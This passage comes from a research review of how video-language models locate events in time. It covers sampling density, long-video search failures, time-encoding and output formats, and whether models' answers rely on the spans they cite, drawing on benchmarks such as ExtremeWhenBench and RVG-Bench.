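Results on very brief events support that possibility. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions for *Moment-Video* that each depend on a brief action or change, such as a ball changing direction. They timed 609 of these events and found that 88% lasted a second or less. Sampling one frame per second has an even chance of missing a half-second event, while sampling five frames per second captures two or three frames of it.

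Denser sampling made some models more accurate, probably because sparser sampling had missed events that those models could recognize. Other models didn't benefit, and scores were low overall. In the main tests, Seed-2.0-Pro did best of the 34 models but answered only 39.6% of the questions correctly.

Liu and colleagues then took a subset of the questions and had people check whether the sampled frames contained enough evidence to answer them. Models still made many errors on the questions with enough evidence, so sampling can't be the cause of those errors. Similarly, scores on the hour-long videos stay low even when the input includes the event, although here the task is to answer questions rather than give times.

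The number of frames needed depends on the question. *EchoPrune* (2026), a paper on removing redundant video tokens, describes the idea of "necessary sampling density" from an earlier benchmark, LSDBench. This is the lowest sampling rate that still allows an accurate answer. Recognizing the room where a conversation takes place may require one frame from several minutes of video. Counting how often someone swings an axe may require several frames per second, but only during the few seconds of swinging.

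### Videos of up to eight hours

Hugging Face's *TimeScope* (2025) tests how well models answer questions as videos get longer. It inserts clips of about five to ten seconds into videos lasting from one minute to eight hours. Some questions require only one frame from the clip, such as which mode of transportation it shows. Others require counting movements, or reading "secret words" from several clips and listing them in chronological order. The last task requires knowing the order of events, but none of the three requires the model to give a timestamp.

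Accuracy fell as the videos got longer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that stayed accurate beyond one hour. Larger models didn't necessarily stay accurate on longer videos. Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and InternVL2.5 models with 2, 4 and 8 billion, all leveled off at roughly the same video length.

Hugging Face suggests that training is partly responsible. Some models accept more than 10,000 frames, but their training data often stops at about 256 frames per clip. Adding frames can make answers worse because the model has had little training on such long inputs. That would also fit the early plateaus in some of the other tests, though those studies didn't train models on longer inputs to check.

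Sampling alone would cause much of the decline for a model limited to 256 frames. In a one-hour video, those frames are 14 seconds apart, and the chance that one falls within an inserted clip is 36% to 71%, depending on the clip's length. In an eight-hour video, they are almost two minutes apart, and the chance falls to between 4% and 9%. The model would need 5,760 evenly spaced frames to guarantee one from a five-second clip in the eight-hour video.

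## Do models look in the wrong place or misjudge the boundaries?

On hour-long videos, models mostly look in the wrong place. The best evidence comes from ExtremeWhenBench, which Seo and Kim of NAVER released in June 2026. On videos of around two minutes, boundary errors seem to be about as common as outright misses. Models can also fail to work out which event an indirect query refers to, although the tests of this use fairly short videos.

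### From 30 seconds to 76 minutes

Seo and Kim tested the same models on Charades-STA's 30-second clips and on their own videos, which average 76 minutes. One query in the released data, *extreme when bench*, asks when an elderly woman with round glasses speaks into a microphone. The video is 94 minutes of Oscars footage, and she speaks from 30:05 to 30:22.

They compared the models with CLIP, the image-text matcher they had also used to check their queries. CLIP scores one frame per second against the query, and a simple rule turns high-scoring frames into a time span. CLIP wasn't trained for temporal grounding, and it can't detect motion because it looks at each frame separately. The table gives each system's best mIoU, except for GPT-5.4 on the long videos, where it shows the result with 64 frames although 512 frames gave a better one (0.042).

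| System | Input for the long videos | Charades-STA (30 s) | ExtremeWhenBench (76 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (open) | 2,048 frames | 0.579 | 0.110 |
| InternVL3.5-8B (open) | 128 frames | 0.359 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 frames | 0.299 | 0.013 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,024 frames | 0.308 | 0.053 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | automatic frame rate | 0.466 | 0.115 |
| CLIP | one frame per second | 0.332 | 0.269 |

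Every video-language model lost at least three quarters of its score on the long videos, while CLIP lost about a fifth. CLIP scored well below Qwen3.5-9B on short clips but more than twice as high on long ones.

The comparison somewhat favors CLIP. It has no frame limit and processes every second of the video, while GPT-5.4's 64 frames would usually miss a nine-second event. Many queries also describe something visible in a single frame, such as a framed photo of a smiling couple, even though Seo and Kim's filter favored questions that need motion or sequence. But missing frames can't explain CLIP's lead over Qwen3.5-9B, which received about four frames of a typical event.

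Qwen3.5-9B ran with its thinking mode off, according to the documentation for NAVER AI's *ExtremeWhenBench* code, so the test doesn't show whether reasoning before answering would help. Seo and Kim also didn't test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Changing the amount of footage

A model can score low on a long video because it looks in the wrong place or because it misjudges the event's boundaries. To separate these errors, Seo and Kim cropped each video to a clip centered on the labeled event and varied the clip's length. A longer clip gives the model more footage to search, while the event's start and end stay equally hard to place. Qwen3.5-9B received 768 frames each time. The second column assumes a nine-second event.

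| Clip length | Event as share of clip | Gap between frames | Qwen3.5-9B's mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 30% | under 0.1 s | 0.572 |
| 1 min | 15% | 0.1 s | 0.541 |
| 5 min | 3% | 0.4 s | 0.466 |
| 10 min | 1.5% | 0.8 s | 0.381 |
| 20 min | 0.8% | 1.6 s | 0.265 |
| 40 min | 0.4% | 3.1 s | 0.098 |
| 76 min (full video) | 0.2% | 5.9 s | 0.053 |

On 30-second clips, Qwen3.5-9B did almost exactly as well as on Charades-STA, so the events themselves don't seem to be harder. Seo and Kim conclude that Gemini-3.5-flash, which scored 0.578 on the clips, also matched its Charades-STA score, but the 0.579 they compare it with is Qwen's score. Gemini scored 0.466 on Charades-STA, so it did considerably better on the 30-second clips. The loose labels in Charades-STA may be one reason, since the *TimeLens* corrections to them raised an earlier Gemini model's score by 18 points.

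Qwen3.5-9B beat CLIP on clips of up to ten minutes but fell behind it at around 20. Gemini-3.5-flash stayed ahead on clips of up to 40 minutes and fell behind only on the full videos. It can evidently search more footage before it breaks down. (Its settings also changed, from five frames per second on clips of up to ten minutes to an automatic rate on longer ones.)

Longer clips have sparser frames, which could lower scores even if searching were easy. But sparser frames can't explain much of Qwen3.5-9B's decline as clips lengthen to about 20 minutes. The model scored 0.265 on 20-minute clips with frames 1.6 seconds apart, but 0.514 on Charades-STA with frames 1.9 seconds apart.

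Beyond 40 minutes, sparse frames seem to matter more than the length of the video. The model scored 0.098 on a 40-minute clip with frames about three seconds apart. Its results on full videos with 1,024 and 2,048 frames suggest that it would score about 0.09 on them at the same spacing. If so, cutting the footage nearly in half improved the score very little, perhaps because 40 minutes is already far more than the model can search.

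The cropping also puts the event in the middle of the clip, so a model that always picked the middle nine seconds would score very well without recognizing anything. Seo and Kim don't report whether the models favor the middle, so the scores on short clips may be a little too high.

Boundary errors still matter. Qwen3.5-9B scores 0.43 below perfect on the 30-second clips, where there is little to search, and another 0.52 lower on the full videos. Perfect search would therefore raise its full-video score more than tenfold but still leave it below 0.6. Label errors and ordinary disagreement about where an event starts and ends probably account for some of the remaining gap.

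### Why padded videos can mislead

A cheaper way to vary the length is to pad short clips with unrelated footage, as Seo and Kim did with Charades-STA before choosing naturally long videos. Qwen3.5-9B did worse on the padded videos than on natural clips of the same length:

| Total length | Padded Charades-STA clips | Crops from long videos |
|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 0.247 | 0.381 |
| 20 min | 0.183 | 0.265 |

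The scores on padded videos make the model's search look worse than it is, because the queries often also match a scene in the padding. Among the 200 worst failures, the share of answers that fell inside the padding rose from 47% at 10 minutes to 74.5% at 20 minutes.

Padding can also make the search easier, because the original clip may stand out from footage taken from a different source. A 30-second clip takes up only 5% of a ten-minute video, so random answers would nearly always land in the padding. But more than half of the worst answers at that length did not, presumably because they overlapped the original clip. The model seems to have often found the clip but misplaced the event within it. TimeScope, from Hugging Face, also inserts short clips into long videos, so its results could be affected in the same way.

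### What 100 failures have in common

Qwen3.5-9B, given 2,048 frames, failed on 1,817 queries, meaning its answers had a temporal IoU below 0.05. Seo and Kim drew 100 of these failures at random and used GPT-5.4 to sort them into five categories. Answers more than five minutes from the labeled event counted as search failures, and closer ones as localization failures. GPT-5.4 classified 85 as search failures and 11 as localization failures. None of the other four failures was a refusal or an answer without readable times.

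With a sample of 100, the 85% has a margin of error of roughly seven points. Seo and Kim report neither a human check of GPT-5.4's labels nor results for other cut-offs. Using a model as the classifier is less worrying here than it would be for a subjective judgment, because a simple distance in time separates the two main categories.

The five-minute limit can count search failures as localization failures. In the Oscars video, the actor Mahershala Ali speaks onstage from 34:17, about four minutes after the woman with round glasses. If a model gave his speech as the answer to the query about her, it would have the wrong person and scene, but the error would still count as a localization failure. The true share of search failures may therefore be higher than 85%.

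In a 76-minute video, a random guess would be more than five minutes from a randomly placed event about 87% of the time. When Qwen3.5-9B failed, its answers were apparently about as far off as random guesses. Even most of the 11 localization failures could be answers that landed near the event by luck.

The sample leaves out the 456 queries on which the model did better. Its average temporal IoU on those queries must have been between 0.35 and 0.55 to produce the overall mIoU of 0.110. The upper end is more likely, because most of the failures probably had no overlap. That end is close to the model's 0.572 on the 30-second clips, so once the model finds the event, it seems to place boundaries about as well as it does on those clips.

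However, a model that answers in the wrong place may have found the event but written the time wrongly. *Temporal Weight Surgery* gives the example of "12.0 - 13.0 seconds" for an event near 12 minutes, which Seo and Kim's rule would count as a search failure. The paper didn't test Qwen3.5-9B, so it's unclear how many of the 85 failures are like this. In the models it did test, most of the errors left after its repairs were not errors in writing the time, and 40% to 47% of answers missed the event entirely.

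Missing frame times can also look like a search failure. NAVER AI warns that one way of running the benchmark removes the absolute times from the frames, and that this cuts mIoU on hour-long videos to about a tenth.

A model may also find the right interval and then lose it while writing its answer. *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking* (2026) examined attention heads, which determine the parts of the input a model draws on at each step. As the models processed the video and the query, a few of these heads concentrated on the correct interval. Once the models began to answer, their attention shifted to visually striking but irrelevant footage.

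This may also happen on longer videos. On videos of at least 30 minutes, *Temporal Weight Surgery* found that the attention of these heads still peaked inside 42% to 56% of the events that the models' answers missed. But strengthening the heads made the models less accurate, so the information may be hard to use.

### Letting CLIP search first

If search is the main problem, a model should do much better when another system does the searching. Seo and Kim tested this in two stages:

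1. CLIP picks the three moments that best match the query, at least a minute apart. The system keeps one minute of video on either side of each, or about six minutes in total.
2. Qwen3.5-9B receives 768 frames from those six minutes and gives the event's start and end.

Combining CLIP with Qwen3.5-9B gave an mIoU of 0.354. With the same number of frames from the full video, Qwen3.5-9B alone scored 0.053, and CLIP alone scored 0.269. So CLIP is much better at finding the region, and Qwen3.5-9B improves the result by looking at that region more closely.

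The frame budgets are equal, but the frames themselves are much denser in the two-stage test, at about half a second apart instead of 5.9 seconds. Some of the sevenfold improvement probably comes from this. A tougher comparison is with Qwen3.5-9B's best result on full videos, 0.110 with 2,048 frames, and the two-stage score is still more than three times as high. (CLIP also has to process about 4,500 frames of an average video, although this is cheap compared with running a large model on them.)

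Seo and Kim then varied how much footage CLIP passed on:

| Moments chosen by CLIP | Footage passed on | Queries with the event included | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with 2.5 minutes on either side | 5 min | 82% | 0.302 |
| 3, with 1 minute on either side | 6 min | – | 0.354 |
| 10, with 1 minute on either side | 20 min | about 97% | 0.295 |

The 97% figure follows from Seo and Kim's human review, which left only 62 queries whose event fell outside CLIP's ten best windows. The figure is slightly inflated because the review had removed 102 other queries that CLIP missed. Giving Qwen3.5-9B all ten windows almost guarantees that the event is in one of them, but the model then has to search 20 minutes of video and does worse than with three windows.

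The result for a single moment also suggests that the cropping test was a little too easy. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.466 on five-minute clips centered on the event. If it did equally well whenever CLIP's five-minute window contained the event, its overall score would be about 0.38, but the actual score was 0.302. CLIP's windows usually have the event off-center and may contain more scenes that resemble the query.

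### Working out which event the query means

ExtremeWhenBench queries describe the event directly, but people often ask for a moment indirectly, for instance by asking what caused something. *RVG-Bench*, a benchmark from October 2026, consists of such indirect queries. In one example, a burglar falls on some stairs, and the model must find the action that caused the fall. The correct span is an earlier scene in which a boy pours water on the stairs. A model that returns the fall has located the event mentioned in the query instead of its cause.

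The benchmark has 1,890 queries about 1,255 short to medium-length videos. The videos average 108 seconds, and the targets average about nine seconds. The best of the 22 models tested, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, got an mIoU of 49.6%, while two people who each answered a sample of 200 queries averaged 65.3%.

To see how much of the difficulty lies in identifying the target, *RVG-Bench* also told the models in words what the target event was, but not when it happened. The models still had to find it in the video.

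| Model | Query only | Query and description of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 49.6% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 44.4% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (no audio) | 38.5% | 53.6% |
| TimeLens-8B (open) | 30.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 26.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| Average of all 22 models | 21.2% | 29.6% |

Most models improved when they had the description, so not knowing which event to look for is one cause of failure. The average was still below 30%, so it isn't the only cause. The gain may also overstate how much this cause matters, because a description supplies details that make the event easier to recognize, even for a model that had already worked out what the query meant.

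Gemini-3-Pro has the largest gain, 19.5 points. However, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the original descriptions, and Gemini-3-Pro refined the time spans before people reviewed them. The reviewers changed only 13% of the spans they kept. Gemini-3-Pro may therefore have an advantage in matching these descriptions to these spans.

Models do less well when they have to write the description themselves. *RVG-Bench* had 15 models describe the target, then locate it in a separate step. Gemini-3-Pro rose from 44.4% to 49.8%, but Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash fell from 49.6% to 44.6%, and the average across all 15 barely changed. When the description is wrong, the model presumably searches for the wrong event.

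The type of query matters too. Gemini-3-Pro scored 63.5% when the query asked for the event just before or after another one, but 31.3% when it asked for a cause or an effect. People also found the second type harder, at 63.9% compared with 85.6%, but their scores fell less. (The human figures for each type come from only 20 queries.)

On these short videos, misplaced boundaries account for a large part of the error. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash reached a temporal IoU of at least 0.3 on 68.0% of queries, but at least 0.7 on only 33.4%. So about a third of its answers missed the event or barely overlapped it, and another third overlapped it but placed the boundaries imprecisely. For people, the two shares were 21.5% and 23%.

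*RVG-Bench* also used GPT-5.5 to label the errors in some models' responses. For Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, GPT-5.5 found localization errors in 34.6% of responses, reasoning errors in 16.9%, perception errors in 13.8% and misunderstood queries in 3.2%. A response could have more than one label, and GPT-5.5 worked from captions instead of the video. The localization label covers any response that identifies the right event but gives inaccurate times, so it doesn't distinguish an answer that is two seconds off from one that is a minute off.

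## Does the way time is encoded and written cause errors?

The way time is encoded and written causes some errors on short clips. A model can recognize the right scene and still give the wrong time, because it depends on software to mark when each frame occurs and then has to express the time in its answer. It is unclear how many errors this causes, because the comparisons with the largest effects changed more than one thing at once, and there are few tests on videos longer than a few minutes.

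### Three ways to mark a frame's time

The table shows what a model might receive for a frame taken 10.2 seconds into a video.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Position embeddings | The frame's tokens carry a position number that depends on the time, such as 20 if each second counts as two positions |
| Timestamp drawn on the frame | The picture has "10.2s" printed in a corner |
| Timestamp as text between frames | The text "10.2 seconds" comes just before the frame's tokens |

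Position embeddings are signals that mark where each token belongs in a sequence. Qwen2.5-VL also uses them to encode time, by giving frames position numbers that are further apart when the frames are further apart in time. The input contains no written timestamps, so the model has to learn how position numbers correspond to seconds.

A model can use a timestamp drawn on the frame only if it can read small digits in an image. Timestamps written as text between frames give the time in the same form that the model will use in its answer, but they add a few tokens per frame. Some systems instead list all the frame times in one sentence before the video, so the model has to match each time to its frame.

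*DATE* (2025), which describes a way to add explicit time tokens to Qwen2.5-VL, notes that the model's position numbers can reach about 10,000 in an hour-long video, with large gaps between frames. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, these large, sparse numbers made it harder for the model to understand long videos. Encoding time this way also required training videos sampled at many different frame rates, which was expensive. The developers therefore switched to text timestamps for Qwen3-VL and trained it on times written both in seconds and in hours, minutes and seconds.

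### Is text really better than position embeddings?

*TimeLens* compared these methods on its three corrected datasets, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some versions marked each frame with its position in the sequence (1, 2, 3) instead of its time. The table gives mIoU, with average video lengths in brackets.

| Method | Charades (30 s) | ActivityNet (135 s) | QVHighlights (150 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position embeddings | 36.6% | 33.1% | 49.2% |
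| Frame numbers drawn on frames | 44.0% | 33.3% | 42.3% |
| Times drawn on frames | 46.3% | 39.8% | 53.6% |
| Times listed before the video | 45.8% | 35.2% | 42.8% |
| Frame numbers as text between frames | 45.6% | 36.9% | 47.2% |
| Times as text between frames | 48.3% | 43.1% | 56.7% |

In *TimeLens*, writing times as text between frames did best on all three datasets, 7.5 to 11.7 points ahead of position embeddings. But this comparison is probably not fair, because all 12 mIoU and recall figures for position embeddings are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for Time-R1-7B, a model from another team. Two separately trained models would almost never match on every figure.

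The paper doesn't explain the match. It describes comparing all the methods after the same kind of reinforcement learning, but it also describes running Time-R1 from that model's own code. The most likely explanation is that the row shows Time-R1 itself, which had different training data. (It could also be a copying error.)

This comparison doesn't establish that position embeddings are worse, because training data alone could account for the whole gap. When *TimeLens* trained its own model on the original, noisier data, still writing times as text between frames, mIoU was 35.6%, 31.3% and 44.6%, lower than the position-embedding results on all three datasets.

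The other rows don't have this problem. In those rows, times drawn on frames scored 2.0 to 3.3 points below times given as text. The real difference may be smaller, because the tests used low-resolution frames to save computing power, with only about 24 tokens per frame for a 150-second video, which may have made the drawn digits hard to read. However, the text version scored higher with half as many distinct frames, one per second versus two for the others.

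The exact time should accompany each frame. Listing the times before the video instead lowered scores by 2.5 points on the 30-second clips but by 13.9 on QVHighlights, perhaps because the model has to match many more times to frames there. Using frame numbers instead of times lowered scores by 2.7 and 9.5 points, respectively.

In *VidToC*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check on position embeddings. They built a video-language model around Qwen2.5-7B and tested methods that discard most visual tokens to save memory. When they applied these methods to an already trained model, adding text timestamps improved its timing on the corrected Charades clips. The timestamps helped much less when the model had been trained with these methods.

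So a model can apparently learn to infer time from the order of the frames. This should be fairly easy on 30-second clips with one frame per second, where the tenth frame always comes about nine seconds in. With a fixed budget of 32 frames, Xiao and colleagues' default, the tenth frame of a 76-minute video would be more than 20 minutes in. Explicit times may matter much more when video lengths vary, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test timing on longer videos.

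### Three ways to give a time

Models also differ in how they output a time. *How Should Video LLMs Output Time?*, a comparison from April 2026, tested three formats:

- **Digits as text.** The model writes a sentence such as "The event happens from 52.0 to 63.0 seconds", one piece at a time, using its ordinary vocabulary.
- **Special time tokens.** The model switches to a separate vocabulary of 13 tokens, such as digits and separators, that it uses only for times and scores.
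- **A distribution.** The model outputs a single marker, and a small added network turns the model's internal state at that point into probabilities for 33 evenly spaced points in the video. The predicted time is their weighted average. In a 32-second video, for example, a 60% probability at 12 seconds and 40% at 13 seconds would give 12.4 seconds. The network does this separately for the start and the end.

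The researchers added each format to the same five small models and fine-tuned them on the same 1.2 million examples, with 32 frames per video. The table gives mIoU on the original Charades-STA for four of the models.

| Model | Digits as text | Time tokens | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-0.5B | 16.2% | 21.9% | 43.4% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 20.8% | 28.1% | 46.6% |
| Molmo2-4B | 23.9% | 32.3% | 56.3% |
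| Molmo2-8B | 27.5% | 35.1% | 57.1% |

The smallest model that predicted times as a distribution did better than the largest model that wrote them as digits. These gaps are far too large to be training noise, since repeated runs varied by only about half a point.

However, the distribution method also had an advantage that has little to do with format. It predicts a position relative to the video's length, and software uses the known length to convert that position to seconds. A model that writes digits has to produce the seconds itself. The example prompts in the paper include the video and the query but not the video's length or the frame times. If the models received no other timing information, a model writing digits would have had to guess the length. For example, an event halfway through the frames would be at 15 seconds in a 30-second video but at 75 seconds in a 150-second video.

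Results for the same model in another paper suggest that writing digits isn't the main limit. *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking* tested the released Molmo2-8B, which also writes times as digits, at its usual two frames per second and up to 384 frames. It scored 63.3% mIoU on the corrected QVHighlights, while the version fine-tuned to write digits scored 21.8% on the original labels. The corrections raised scores by only a few points for the models tested on both sets of labels, so they can't explain a gap of more than 40 points. More frames and better timing information probably explain much of the gap.

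### Missing the event or misplacing its boundaries

*How Should Video LLMs Output Time?* also sorted the errors of three systems, one for each format, on Charades-STA, counting any answer with a temporal IoU below 0.5 as an error. The last column combines the error shares with each system's published R@0.5, on the assumption that both describe the same version of the system.

| System | Format | R@0.5 | Errors that miss the event entirely | Share of all queries |
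|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTimeLLM | Digits as text | 27.5% | 61.4% | about 45% |
| TRACE | Time tokens | 40.3% | 54.1% | about 32% |
| DisTime | Distribution | 60.3% | 29.3% | about 12% |

DisTime made fewer errors, and most of them (66.5%) were boundary errors. The paper concludes that predicting a distribution stops a model from guessing wildly.

That may be part of the reason, but the published systems differ in much more than format. VTimeLLM is built on Vicuna-7B, an early open language model, while DisTime uses the newer InternVL2.5-8B, which may be better at recognizing events. The error categories also overlap. The paper counts misunderstood queries separately, such as confusing opening a cabinet with closing it, but some of those answers also miss the event entirely, so the true share of complete misses could be higher for all three systems.

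### Asking yes or no instead

If models recognize events but struggle to output times, it should help not to ask them for times at all. Huang, Devereux and Wang (2026), in *Your VLM Already Knows When*, tested this with four open models and no additional training. For a 30-second Charades-STA clip and a query such as "person sits on a couch", their method works like this:

1. Software picks 12 evenly spaced points in the video, about 2.5 seconds apart. At each point, it shows the model three nearby frames and asks, "Does this clip show person sits on a couch? Answer Yes or No."
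2. The software ignores the answer itself and records the probability that the model gave to "yes".
3. It keeps up to three of the highest-scoring points that are more than eight seconds apart.
4. It asks the same question at eight more points around each of these, and uses both rounds of scores to choose the best moment.
5. It returns an eight-second span centered on that moment.

Using the probability of "yes" instead of the answer itself is essential because the models answer "yes" too rarely. In one check, the answer was "no" for 88.3% of the short clips, although 27.9% of the clips fell within the event. The median probability of "yes" was 0.20 for clips within the event and 0.04 for the rest, so the probabilities rank the clips roughly correctly even when the answers are wrong.

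The table compares R@0.5 on Charades-STA with that of the same models when asked directly for a start and end time.

| Model | Asked for times | Asked yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 3.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.4% | 56.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 0.1% | 47.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 2.3% | 39.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by how they have to answer rather than by what they perceive. Some of the failures look like output problems. LLaVA-NeXT-Video gave no readable pair of times for 69% of the queries, and InternVL2 tended to give a time range covering the entire video. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL to reason before giving a time, none of its 400 responses were in a readable format.

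But the direct test was weak, because the models got 16 frames and the length of the video but no frame times. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 53.6% with its normal video input, according to a figure that Huang and colleagues take from another paper. Compared with that score, asking yes or no improves the result by about 3 points, not 28.

Adding frame times to the direct prompt didn't help either. On 400 sampled queries, it cut Qwen2.5-VL's R@0.5 from 37.0% to 18.5%, and a third of the outputs didn't follow the requested format. This is consistent with the *TimeLens* result because *TimeLens* first trained the model to use text timestamps. A model that has learned to get time from position embeddings may not benefit from an unfamiliar format.

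The yes-or-no method had other advantages. It showed the model three frames at each of up to 36 points, while the direct test used 16 frames in total. Its eight-second span came from the average event length in the Charades-STA training labels, so the model never had to estimate how long an event lasts. Span length strongly affects scores with these labels, which is why padding GPT-6-Luna's spans raised its score so much.

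A fixed span works badly when event lengths vary. If a span of length W is centered on an event of length g, the best possible temporal IoU is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\min(W, g)}{\max(W, g)}$$

For ActivityNet Captions, Huang and colleagues used an 80-second span. Unless the start or end of the video cuts it short, a span of that length can reach an IoU of 0.5 only for events of about 40 to 160 seconds, yet 38% of the events last less than 15 seconds. With Qwen2.5-VL, the method reached an R@0.5 of only 26.7%, even though it often found the right moment.

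The method is also slow. It runs the model 36 times for each Charades-STA query and takes a median of 14.4 seconds on part of an A100 GPU. Using five frames at each point instead of three raised Qwen2.5-VL's R@0.5 on Charades-STA to 62.3%, but it requires processing more images.

The title's claim that the model "already knows when" goes further than the evidence. The model only judges whether a few frames match a description, and the software supplies the time based on where in the video it took those frames. The results show that these models can recognize many events that they fail to locate when asked directly, but not that a model processing the whole video has determined when the event happens.

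### Signs of timing inside the model

*MLLMs Know When Before Speaking* tests that second claim more directly. The researchers blocked one attention head at a time from connecting the words of the query to the video, and measured how much mIoU fell. Blocking made much difference for only a few of the hundreds of heads.

For each model, they took the five most important attention heads and recorded which frames those heads focused on before the model began answering. If the model's answer looked unreliable, they cropped the video to the stretch with the most attention and asked again. This raised mIoU by 1.3 to 3.5 points for MiMo-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B on the three corrected short-video datasets.

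These gains suggest that models lose some timing information between processing the video and writing the answer. But part of the improvement may come from cropping, which lets the model see the remaining frames in more detail and removes distracting scenes. On QVHighlights, the attention signal alone was also less accurate than the written answers of all three models, with an mIoU of 51.7% compared with 51.8% to 63.3%.

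A model's confidence might be another way to detect lost timing information, but the evidence is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that three older models trained for temporal grounding were confident in 77% to 80% of their wrong answers. Confidence was more informative for Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B, whose less confident answers tended to be less accurate.

### Would the same fixes help with an hour of video?

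Direct evidence is scarce. Wu and colleagues list more than 30 video-language models trained or adapted for temporal grounding, but Seo and Kim know of none with published results on hour-long videos.

Explicit frame times clearly matter at that length. NAVER AI warns that scores collapse without them, but the warning applies to models that normally receive them, so it doesn't show which way of marking time is best. Explicit times also aren't enough on their own, since Qwen3.5-9B had them on ExtremeWhenBench and still mostly searched the wrong part of the video.

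Output formats that work on short clips may also be too coarse for long ones. The original VTimeLLM writes times as steps from 00 to 99. Each step is about 0.3 seconds in a 30-second clip but 45 seconds in a 76-minute video. In the longer video, a one-step span could reach a temporal IoU of at most 0.2 for a nine-second event.

Predicting time as the weighted average of a distribution over 33 points has a different problem: in a long video, small errors in the probabilities become large errors in time. In a 76-minute video, the points are 142 seconds apart, though the average can fall anywhere between them. Moving 1% of the probability to a point an hour away shifts the predicted time by 36 seconds, four times the length of a typical event in ExtremeWhenBench. In a 30-second clip, the same mistake shifts it by at most 0.3 seconds. If the model gives equal probability to two similar scenes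 an hour apart, the average falls halfway between them, where neither occurs. Using more points would reduce the spacing but wouldn't fix the errors caused by averaging.

Digits can express any time exactly, but on long videos models can make mistakes in writing them that are impossible on a 30-second clip. *Temporal Weight Surgery* found two such mistakes, mixed-up units and dropped digits.

The yes-or-no method already performs poorly on videos of a few minutes. On TACoS, a set of cooking videos averaging 6.7 minutes, Qwen2.5-VL's R@0.5 was 13.0%. The sampled points were close enough together that at least one should fall within the event about 91% of the time, but across the models tested, the method chose a moment within the event for only 27% to 39% of queries. On Charades-STA, the figure for Qwen2.5-VL was 67.7%. Length may not be the only reason, since many actions in a cooking video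 look alike, but each extra minute adds moments that could score higher than the right one.

Each TACoS query took 120 runs of the model and a median of 95.6 seconds. At the same spacing and speed, a 76-minute video would take about 1,100 runs and 15 minutes per query.

In Seo and Kim's tests on hour-long videos, CLIP, which scores each frame separately, beat every video-language model. This suggests that scoring short pieces of a video separately could work at this length. A video-language model that processes several frames together might recognize actions that CLIP misses, but Huang and colleagues tested nothing longer than the TACoS videos.

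## Do answers depend on the times a model cites?

In small open models, answers often depend only weakly on the cited times. In November 2026, Shu and colleagues at the University of Trento tested ten temporally grounded reasoning models, which are trained to cite a time span as evidence and then answer. By the researchers' main measure, nine of the ten rely on their cited spans less than the general-purpose models they were built from do. The evidence is strong for about five of the nine, and the test videos average 101 seconds.

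An answer may not depend on the span a model cites, even when that span is right. A viewer who checks the span would then wrongly conclude that the model had used that footage. This problem is different from citing the wrong time, which models often did on VideoZeroBench even when they answered correctly.

### Deleting the evidence from existing benchmarks

Shu and colleagues first checked whether existing benchmarks could measure this dependence (grounding reliance). They took questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly on four benchmarks (DeVE-QA, NExT-GQA, ReXTime and CG-Bench), deleted the annotated evidence from each video and asked the questions again. The model still answered about 90% correctly, slightly less than when they deleted a random segment of the same length. Two other open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, gave similar results.

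Some of these questions can be answered without the video. Given only the question and the options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got around 40% right, well above chance. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) cautions that such a score doesn't show whether the model used general knowledge, exploited flaws in the benchmark or had seen the questions in training. Other questions can be answered from outside the annotated span because the rest of the video shows the same thing. If a child plays on a lawn for a minute and the span covers ten seconds of it, the other fifty seconds also show what the child is doing.

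Sparse sampling may be another reason on CG-Bench, whose videos average 27 minutes. The paper's other tests gave models at most 128 frames per video. At that cap, frames would be about 13 seconds apart, and a typical 19-second evidence span would contain one or two. Deleting so few frames might change little even if the span were essential.

The annotated spans still help systems that have to rely on them. In *Beneath the Scores*, Gong, Sun and Liu (2026) tested three open video systems on 2,522 CG-Bench questions about videos with a median length of 26 minutes. The systems answered 27% to 35% of questions correctly when given the whole video and 47% to 49% when given only the annotated span. However, a model with the whole video can often reach the same answer without using that span.

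### Putting the evidence in one place

To measure reliance, Shu and colleagues needed questions that a model could answer only from a known stretch of video. They built ReliaNeedle by inserting a short clip of a person performing an action into an unrelated video. Each of the 725 videos has one multiple-choice question about its clip, such as whether a person took, ate, put down or threw a sandwich.

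Two people checked 1,000 candidate questions and rejected 275. Of those, most were badly posed, 32 could be answered without the clip, and 46 used a clip that shared content with the surrounding video. The inserted clips average 15 seconds, and sampling about one frame per second always gives the model at least three frames of each. Deleting the clips reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on questions it had answered correctly to below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

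### How ReGAP works

The researchers' measure, the Reliance Gap or ReGAP, compares deleting the cited span with deleting other footage. For each question, it works like this:

1. The model receives the full video, cites a span and chooses an answer.
2. Software deletes the frames in the cited span, plus one second on either side, and the model responds again. The software records the probability that the model now gives to its original answer.
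3. The software repeats this with three random blocks of the same length from elsewhere in the video and averages the three probabilities.

The two probabilities are then compared as log-odds:

$$c = \operatorname{logit}(\bar{p}_{\text{random}}) - \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{cited}}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{ReGAP} = \frac{\text{average of } c \text{ over all questions}}{\tau}$$

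Here τ is the model's typical confidence, the average size of its log-odds on the full videos.

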